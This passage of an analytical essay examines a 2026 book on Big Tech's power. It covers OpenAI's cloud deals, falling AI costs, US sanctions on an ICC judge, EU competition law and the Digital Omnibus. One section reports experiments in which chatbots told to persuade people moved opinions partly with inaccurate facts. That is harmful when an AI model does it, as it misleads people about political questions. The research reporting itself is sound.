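The two companies have since loosened their partnership further. In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it could sell all its products through any cloud provider and that Microsoft's licence to its technology, which runs until 2032, was no longer exclusive. Microsoft receives 20% of OpenAI's revenue, according to Heise's *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen their billion-dollar partnership*. The new agreement caps the total payments, which end in 2030.

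OpenAI is a very large customer of Microsoft, and agreed in 2025 to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. Prior (2026) reports in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* that Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from its dealings with OpenAI in the year to June 2026. The two companies depend on each other, since Microsoft would struggle to replace a customer of that size.

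OpenAI has reduced its dependence on Microsoft mainly by turning to other large companies. Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, according to Marketing Edge. OpenAI can bargain better with several suppliers, but this does less to address concerns about the collective power of big technology companies, because much of the money still goes to them.

### Newcomers and cheaper models

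The best evidence against Nemitz's prediction is that two of the three leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, are newcomers. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index on 28 October 2026, but three weeks later, in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, the firm ranked Google's latest model third, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft had none in the top three, so AI has not simply made all five companies stronger at what they do.

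But the lead is shifting among Google and two companies that rent chips from Google, Amazon and Microsoft. A start-up can overtake Google with a better model and still pay one of these cloud providers for the computing behind every answer.

Open-weight models are a bigger problem for the argument. They have trailed the best closed models by only four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and the strongest of them are Chinese. A ministry that can accept a four-month delay can run such a model on its own machines, where no company in California can switch it off. The ministry still needs chips, and it relies on developers to keep releasing new models, which they have no duty to do.

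AI prices are also falling so fast that a small firm can often afford what only a giant could afford a year earlier. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. A score of 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent.

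The newest models are still expensive to develop. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. A town hall that wants to summarise letters can cheaply use last year's model, but a company competing with OpenAI needs a newer one, as does a state trying to find flaws in its software before an attacker does. So AI is spreading and concentrating at once, and how much the concentration matters depends on how much the last few months of progress are worth.

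Pfeffer and colleagues also doubt that AI can innovate, but this doubt is now out of date. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about how well computers can approximate the best solution to hard problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. The argument about power doesn't depend on the doubt and is stronger without it, because a machine that can make discoveries is worth more to whoever controls it than one that can only rearrange what people already know.

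### Persuasion with and without a profile

Nemitz fears that a company that knows a person well can also influence their politics. If he is right, a chatbot with access to profiles should be much more persuasive than one without. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested a version of this idea in three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with one of 19 models, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular position. The researchers compared these participants with people who had no persuasive conversation.

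The team tried three ways of personalising the arguments. In the simplest, they gave the model the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it. In the other two, they trained models on this information and details such as age, gender and party. Personalisation added 0.43 percentage points on average, and no method added more than 1 point.

Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. The facts were not always right, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A month after participants talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

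These results weaken the case for treating profiles as the main source of political influence, at least in conversation, but they don't settle it. The models had only a few facts that people had volunteered, whereas Google and Meta have years of searches and clicks. Platforms also use profiles to choose who sees a message, which the experiments could not measure because the researchers paid people to take part.

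The 2025 experiments also suggest who could use this kind of influence. The team had a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, write at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, level with one version of GPT-4o. On this evidence, a campaign would not need the largest model. But the second model was itself a version of GPT-4o, so the method still partly depended on OpenAI.

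Newer AI systems can be more persuasive than skilled people. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They let the debaters choose the issues, paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The gap narrowed after the debaters spent two four-hour sessions studying the AI that had beaten them, but it disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and as slowly as a human. The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from the amount of information it can supply, which doesn't depend on knowing the listener.

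Several companies sell models that can do this, so no single one controls the supply. But about a billion people use OpenAI's products, and the company can change how ChatGPT answers a political question for all of them. A campaign cannot buy that kind of influence. Neither study tested it, because researchers had told the models to argue for a position.

### Nicolas Guillou and US sanctions

A further problem for European governments is that nearly all the companies that own the chips and clouds are American. Pfeffer and colleagues put US dominance of Europe's digital markets at 90%, without a source or a definition. A more common figure comes from the European Commission's 2023 report on the Digital Decade, which says that the EU relies on foreign countries for more than 80% of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. That figure includes Asian manufacturers,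 so it doesn't measure dependence on the United States either. The picture is clearer in Europe's cloud market, where Synergy Research Group estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had a share of about 70%, and European providers about 15%.

German public spending illustrates this dependence. According to the book, the 2024 federal budget provided about 118 million euros for digital sovereignty and for sovereign data infrastructure and AI, while Microsoft received 204.5 million euros for licences. Any supplier would have charged something for office software, so the comparison is better evidence of the government's priorities than of lock-in. The book's figures on Oracle are more worrying. Oracle products process 75% of the federal administration's data, and in 2023 the interior ministry signed a five-year framework agreement with the company worth almost 4 billion euros. Moving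 that much data to another system would be slow and risky, which gives Oracle bargaining power over prices.

Pfeffer and colleagues also warn that data stored with the American cloud giants may reach the National Security Agency (NSA) at any time under the CLOUD Act and other US security laws. The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American law enforcement demand data that US companies hold abroad, but it requires legal process such as a warrant. The NSA relies mainly on a separate law, section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Both laws apply to data in European data centres run by American companies.

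Their most vivid example is Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court and one of the judges who issued an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in November 2024. The US government sanctioned Guillou in August 2025. By the book's account, he then lost his accounts with Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal, and could no longer pay with Visa, Mastercard or American Express. Pfeffer and colleagues conclude that life can change quickly once a person is "in the crosshairs of the monopolists".

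However, the US government had singled out Guillou, not the monopolists. US sanctions forbid American companies to provide goods or services to the people on the list, and managers who ignore them risk prison. Amazon had no dispute with Guillou but could not legally keep him as a customer. Elsewhere Nemitz describes companies that treat the law as optional. In this case, they promptly obeyed the law of a country where Guillou had no vote.

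The companies' size still matters, because it lets an American order disrupt a French judge's daily life. If Europeans mostly paid and shopped through European firms, the same sanctions would have hurt him less, though how much less is uncertain. Guillou told *Le Monde* that he was "effectively blacklisted by much of the world's banking system", which includes banks outside the United States. A European bank may turn away a sanctioned customer to avoid risking its own access to dollars.

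The case involves no AI, and Amazon is the only one of Nemitz's five companies in it, but it is relevant to the cloud because Washington could impose the same kind of sanctions on an institution. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court. Pfeffer and colleagues report that the court has since decided to replace Microsoft's programs with open-source ones from a company owned by the German state, though they mistake the court for the International Court of Justice.

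Guillou's case is therefore better evidence of American state power than of corporate power, and the two require different responses. Splitting Amazon into three American companies would not have helped him. A European alternative would have, but only if its owners could safely ignore the US Treasury.

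## Democratic counterweights and the dispute over the EU's Digital Omnibus

Nemitz wants parliaments to limit the power of big technology companies through binding law. In 2018, when companies and governments were publishing ethics codes for AI, he feared that the codes would replace legislation. He preferred law because elected representatives make it and the state can enforce it against a company that does not want to comply. He also relied on a principle of German constitutional law that parliament itself must decide matters essential to fundamental rights or to the state.

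Pfeffer and colleagues add that an EU law needs a majority among national governments and another in the European Parliament. They say there are more than 80 AI ethics codes and see no evidence that these have changed how the AI giants behave. They don't describe looking for such evidence, but they say a company that ignores a code usually faces no consequences. They still think ethics can guide individual engineers and help to educate people about AI.

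### Thirty years of light regulation

Pfeffer and colleagues argue that missing and unenforced laws have subsidised digital companies for 30 years by letting them escape costs that others had to bear. A newspaper is responsible for everything on its website, whereas a platform has mostly had to act only once it learned that something was illegal. They say this difference makes a press website 8% more expensive on average, but give no source.

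The thesis helps explain how platforms could grow so cheaply, but not why the winners were American, since European start-ups had similar freedom and mostly stayed small. Investors and a large home market must have mattered too.

Pfeffer and colleagues also reject the demand that legislators wait for empirical proof of harm. A technology can reach a billion people before anyone has measured its effects, and by then it is hard to give up. They prefer the precautionary principle, which requires those who create a risk to assess it in advance. This is reasonable for harm that is difficult to reverse, but they are inconsistent about requiring evidence, since they dismiss the complaint that Europe over-regulates partly because that complaint lacks reliable empirical support. If legislators may act on a plausible risk, they should at least check afterwards whether the law worked.

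### Opening up dominant companies

Requiring competing systems to interoperate, or work together, would let users switch without losing their contacts or files, and would weaken lock-in such as Nvidia's. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's 2022 law on the conduct of dominant platforms, already requires WhatsApp to exchange messages with other services that ask for it. In November 2025 Meta announced the first two, BirdyChat and Haiket, both very small. The requirement is of limited value if the best rivals don't want to use it, and Signal and Threema, which Pfeffer and colleagues recommend as alternatives to WhatsApp, had declined to connect because of privacy concerns.

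The 2026 book also calls for laws that break up excessive concentrations of power, without saying which companies to split or how to separate their functions. As a precedent for action against Nvidia, it cites a case in which the Commission supposedly made Microsoft unbundle its hardware and software, but the 2004 decision was about software. Microsoft had to offer Windows without its media player and give makers of rival server programs the information they needed to work with Windows. Hardly anyone bought the reduced Windows, which cost the same as the full version. The information was more useful to competitors, although the Commission had to impose further fines to make Microsoft provide it.

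The most radical structural proposal is to let authorities intervene against a dominant company before it has abused its position. EU competition law currently allows companies to be dominant and punishes them only for abuse, which can take years to prove. But market share would be a poor basis for deciding when to intervene. An authority that had acted on ChatGPT's share in 2025 would have restrained OpenAI just as Google was starting to take its users. Nemitz's four sources of power might be a better test, but nobody has turned them into a legal threshold.

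The Digital Markets Act is a partial counterweight to the power of the largest platforms. The Commission designates these platforms as "gatekeepers", which must follow a fixed list of rules whether or not they have abused their position. It may also order a company to sell a business, but only after repeated violations, so Pfeffer and colleagues are not quite right that the law cannot break up existing oligopolies.

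In April 2025 the Commission issued its first DMA fines. It fined Apple 500 million euros for stopping app developers from steering customers to cheaper offers elsewhere, and Meta 200 million euros for making users choose between a paid subscription and letting it combine their data for advertising. Each fine equalled about half a day of the company's revenue. Meta's change of policy was more important than the fines. It agreed to give EU users a free option with less personalised advertising from January 2026.

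American courts have considered stronger measures. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, but in September 2025 he refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. He banned exclusive distribution deals and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. Both sides appealed in early 2026. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally monopolised two markets in advertising technology, and the Justice Department asked her to order the sale of Google's ad exchange. In June 2025 a court refused to dismiss the department's case against Apple over the iPhone.

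Meta won the case that the FTC brought in 2020 to undo its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. Judge James Boasberg ruled in November 2025 that the FTC had not shown that Meta was currently a monopolist, given competition from TikTok and YouTube. The FTC appealed in January 2026. The ruling supports Nemitz's complaint that competition law comes too late, since Meta bought the companies in 2012 and 2014 and the judge had to assess the market as it stood in 2025. It also supports the objection that dominance can fade without a break-up.

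### Who should enforce the law?

Pfeffer and colleagues consider weak enforcement at least as serious a problem as missing law. A company like Google deals with every regulator and knows the whole situation, while each regulator knows only its own part. They would therefore put competition, consumer protection, data protection and AI under one independent authority. Their model is the FTC, which handles the first three and fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 for breaking its privacy commitments. The largest GDPR fine, which Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023, was 1.2 billion euros.

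A merged regulator would also concentrate public power, so a hostile government would need to capture only one body. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners. Pfeffer and colleagues take the administration's attack on the agency's independence as a sign of how much the agency matters, but it also illustrates the risk of a merger.

Europe's present arrangement isn't a very good safeguard either. GDPR cases against Google, Meta and Apple mostly go to the Irish regulator because the companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. The book's more modest proposal, an EU law that lets separate authorities share their investigative findings, seems better. Germany's competition authority has already shown that such cooperation can work. It relied on data-protection rules to act against Facebook's merging of personal data, and the Court of Justice accepted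 this approach in 2023, provided that the authority consults the data regulators.

Regulators can also fail to act, so Pfeffer and colleagues want citizens and civil-society groups to be able to sue under every EU digital law. The GDPR already allows this to some extent, but they say it is unclear whether the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, does. Such challenges can be effective. At the Commission, Nemitz was responsible for the Privacy Shield, an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States. The Court of Justice struck it down in 2020 in a case that began with a complaint by the Austrian activist Max Schrems.

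Pfeffer and colleagues would also punish companies for lying to legislators. EU competition law already penalises false information, and Facebook was penalised under it over WhatsApp, but they say that nothing similar applies to hearings on new laws. Such a penalty would be hard to use against a forecast that a law will ruin the internet, but would work better for statements of fact if someone can get the evidence. In April 2025 an American judge found that an Apple finance executive had lied under oath about App Store fees. She could show this because the court had obtained Apple's internal documents, which a parliamentary committee in Brussels usually can't do.

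### Testing, profiles and public infrastructure

In 2018 Nemitz proposed assessing the impact of AI at three levels. Parliaments would examine what a new technology might do to democracy, the rule of law and fundamental rights before deciding how to regulate it. Developers and the organisations that use their systems would then assess each system against legal standards, with public authorities checking their work. Finally, anyone affected by an AI system would have a right to an explanation of how it works and how it affects them, even if it processes no personal data.

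In their 2026 book, Pfeffer and colleagues argue that outsiders, not only manufacturers, should check AI before it goes on sale, just as an independent body must approve a new type of car and a homeowner often needs permission for a small extension. Under the AI Act, manufacturers certify most high-risk systems themselves. The book says they certify all products this way, but AI in many medical devices, for example, needs outside approval. General-purpose chatbots would be harder to test than cars because people use them for more things than an examiner could try, but an examiner could still look for particular dangers, such as help with cyberattacks.

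Pfeffer and colleagues also want to ban comprehensive personality profiles, though they don't say when a profile becomes comprehensive. They argue that such profiles already break the GDPR's rule against collecting more data than necessary, which suggests that Europe needs enforcement more than a new ban. One of their reasons for the ban is that profiles could make chatbots more persuasive, but experiments in which personal details made little difference weaken it. The experiments don't affect their other reason, that a government with access to the profiles could identify and silence its opponents.

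Their last remedy is public investment. EuroStack is a proposal for an independent European digital infrastructure, and the EU is already building "AI Factories", publicly funded computing centres for researchers and smaller companies. Pfeffer and colleagues also want a common operating system for public administration. Experience with leaving Microsoft is mixed. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein, with 60,000 public employees, is moving to open-source software, but Munich made the same move and later returned to Microsoft.

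They admit that Elon Musk's Colossus data centre alone will be larger than all the AI Factories combined, but claim that decentralised processing can be as efficient as centralised processing. This is plausible for running models but much less so for training them, because training requires thousands of chips to keep exchanging results, which is much slower over the internet than inside one building. Google DeepMind researchers described a partial solution in 2023, in which each site trains on its own for hundreds of steps before sharing what it has learned. A year later, the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train a fairly small model across three continents.

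In late 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs used about a thousandth of the computing power of the leading runs. Their computing power was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for the leading runs. At those rates, the decentralised runs would take about five years to catch up, and many of the chips might still belong to Amazon or Google.

### What the Digital Omnibus changes

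On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend many of the laws that Nemitz wants it to enforce. One part covers the AI Act, and the other covers the GDPR and other rules on data, cookies and cybersecurity.

| Subject | Commission's proposal | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI | Postpone duties due from August 2026 | In force: duties start on 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into other products |
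| AI-made sexual images | No new ban | In force: bans on intimate images without consent and on child abuse material apply from 2 December 2026 |
| Definition of personal data | Narrow it | Governments want to keep the current definition |
| AI development | Make it easier to use personal data, including some sensitive data | Governments agree, with more safeguards |
| Cookies | Fewer banners and a choice saved in the browser | Governments would require no consent for measuring audiences or securing a device |
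| Cybersecurity incidents | One EU reporting portal | Governments prefer national portals |

The AI part of the Digital Omnibus is law. Governments and Parliament reached a deal on 7 May 2026. Hogan Lovells' *EU legislators agree to delay for high-risk AI rules* attributes the delay to the time companies need to prepare and the need for technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records the deal's approval in June. The changes took effect on 27 July, six days before many of the high-risk duties would have applied, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

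The data part is stalled in Parliament. EU governments agreed their position on 21 October (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026), but talks can't start until Parliament has one too. A draft report there would strengthen privacy and drop some of the relief for companies, according to MLex's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus*. Members had been aiming for a vote in February 2027. In December, however, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that negotiations had paused because of a split in the centre-right EPP, the largest group.

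The definition of personal data matters most for Nemitz's argument. Suppose an advertising company holds years of someone's browsing history under a code number, and only another company can link the number to a name. Under the Commission's proposal, the history would not be personal data for the advertising company if that company had no realistic way to identify the person. The GDPR would then not apply to its use of the history, so some of the profiles that Nemitz wants to ban could be exempt. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the EU's data-protection supervisor, warned that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data" (quoted in White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

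### Lobbying, consultation and elections

Pfeffer and colleagues accuse the Commission of giving in to lobbyists and of failing to consult the public first. The second charge is too strong, since the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* lists a call for evidence from 16 September 2025 and a staff working document. But as Turki (2026) notes in *Digitaler Omnibus*, the Commission published its proposal only two months after the call and without a comprehensive impact assessment.

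Turki describes a European Trade Union Institute study which concludes that the proposal would weaken workers' data rights, the kind of problem a fuller assessment might have caught. In disputes with Uber, drivers have used their right to see their own data, but the Commission wanted to let companies refuse requests made for purposes other than data protection.

To support its charge about lobbying, the book cites technology industry spending of 151 million euros in Brussels in the first nine months of 2025. The figure comes from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, but the group presented it as a yearly total, based on companies' own declarations and up from 113 million euros in 2023. The spending shows how much the industry cared about EU law, but not what effect it had. CCIA Europe, a lobby group for companies such as Google and Amazon, wanted a "more ambitious, all-encompassing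 review", according to Agence Europe's *Omnibus simplification package marks start of long battle over EU's digital framework*. The governments have since rejected the new definition of personal data.

The book also blames pressure from the Trump administration and the shift to the right in the 2024 European elections. Blaming the elections is awkward for Nemitz. If law deserves respect because elected majorities make it, then a new majority's decision to weaken a law deserves the same respect. He can't treat the GDPR as democratic and its amendment as an attack on democracy merely because he prefers the original. He can still object that the Commission skipped steps that make legislation democratic, or that the changes violate fundamental rights, which no ordinary majority may remove.

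### Does the GDPR help Google?

The Commission says it wants to simplify overlapping rules that hold back European companies. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, made the same complaint about the rules in his 2024 report on competitiveness. The Commission estimates that businesses would save 5 billion euros, according to White & Case (2026). There is also a practical argument for changing the AI Act, since a company can't easily prove that its system meets a requirement before the technical standards for it exist.

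A better argument for the changes starts from Nemitz's own warning that dominant companies can turn the law against newcomers. The GDPR may have helped them in this way. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg examined its effects by tracking which outside vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics.

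One week after the GDPR took effect in May 2018, the sites were using 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep large vendors than small ones, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%. Most of the increase came from vendors that handle personal data, and Google and Facebook gained relative to the others. A website owner who is unsure what the law allows may feel safer using Google than a start-up.

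The overall effect had disappeared by the end of 2018 as the sites went back to using more vendors. The study also measured how many websites used a vendor, not how much money the vendor made. Pfeffer and colleagues are right that the American companies dominated Europe before the GDPR, so the law can't have created their dominance. But the effect lasted in advertising, the category that regulators were watching most closely. This suggests that the stricter enforcement Nemitz wants could strengthen the largest companies. His best answer to this is in the 2026 book, which urges data-protection authorities to concentrate on the companies that collect the most data. If regulators acted against Google first, website owners would have less reason to think it the safe choice.

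The Omnibus would reduce concentration only if it helped small companies more than large ones. In *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, Berjon agrees with the aim of simplification but finds that only a few of the Commission's data provisions achieve it, while more of them would work against its stated goals. A narrower definition of personal data would have helped small advertising companies, but also the giants that trade data on a much larger scale. The AI part eases some requirements specifically for smaller businesses, but its main benefit, the delay of rules for high-risk systems, is available to large companies such as Microsoft as well as to start-ups.
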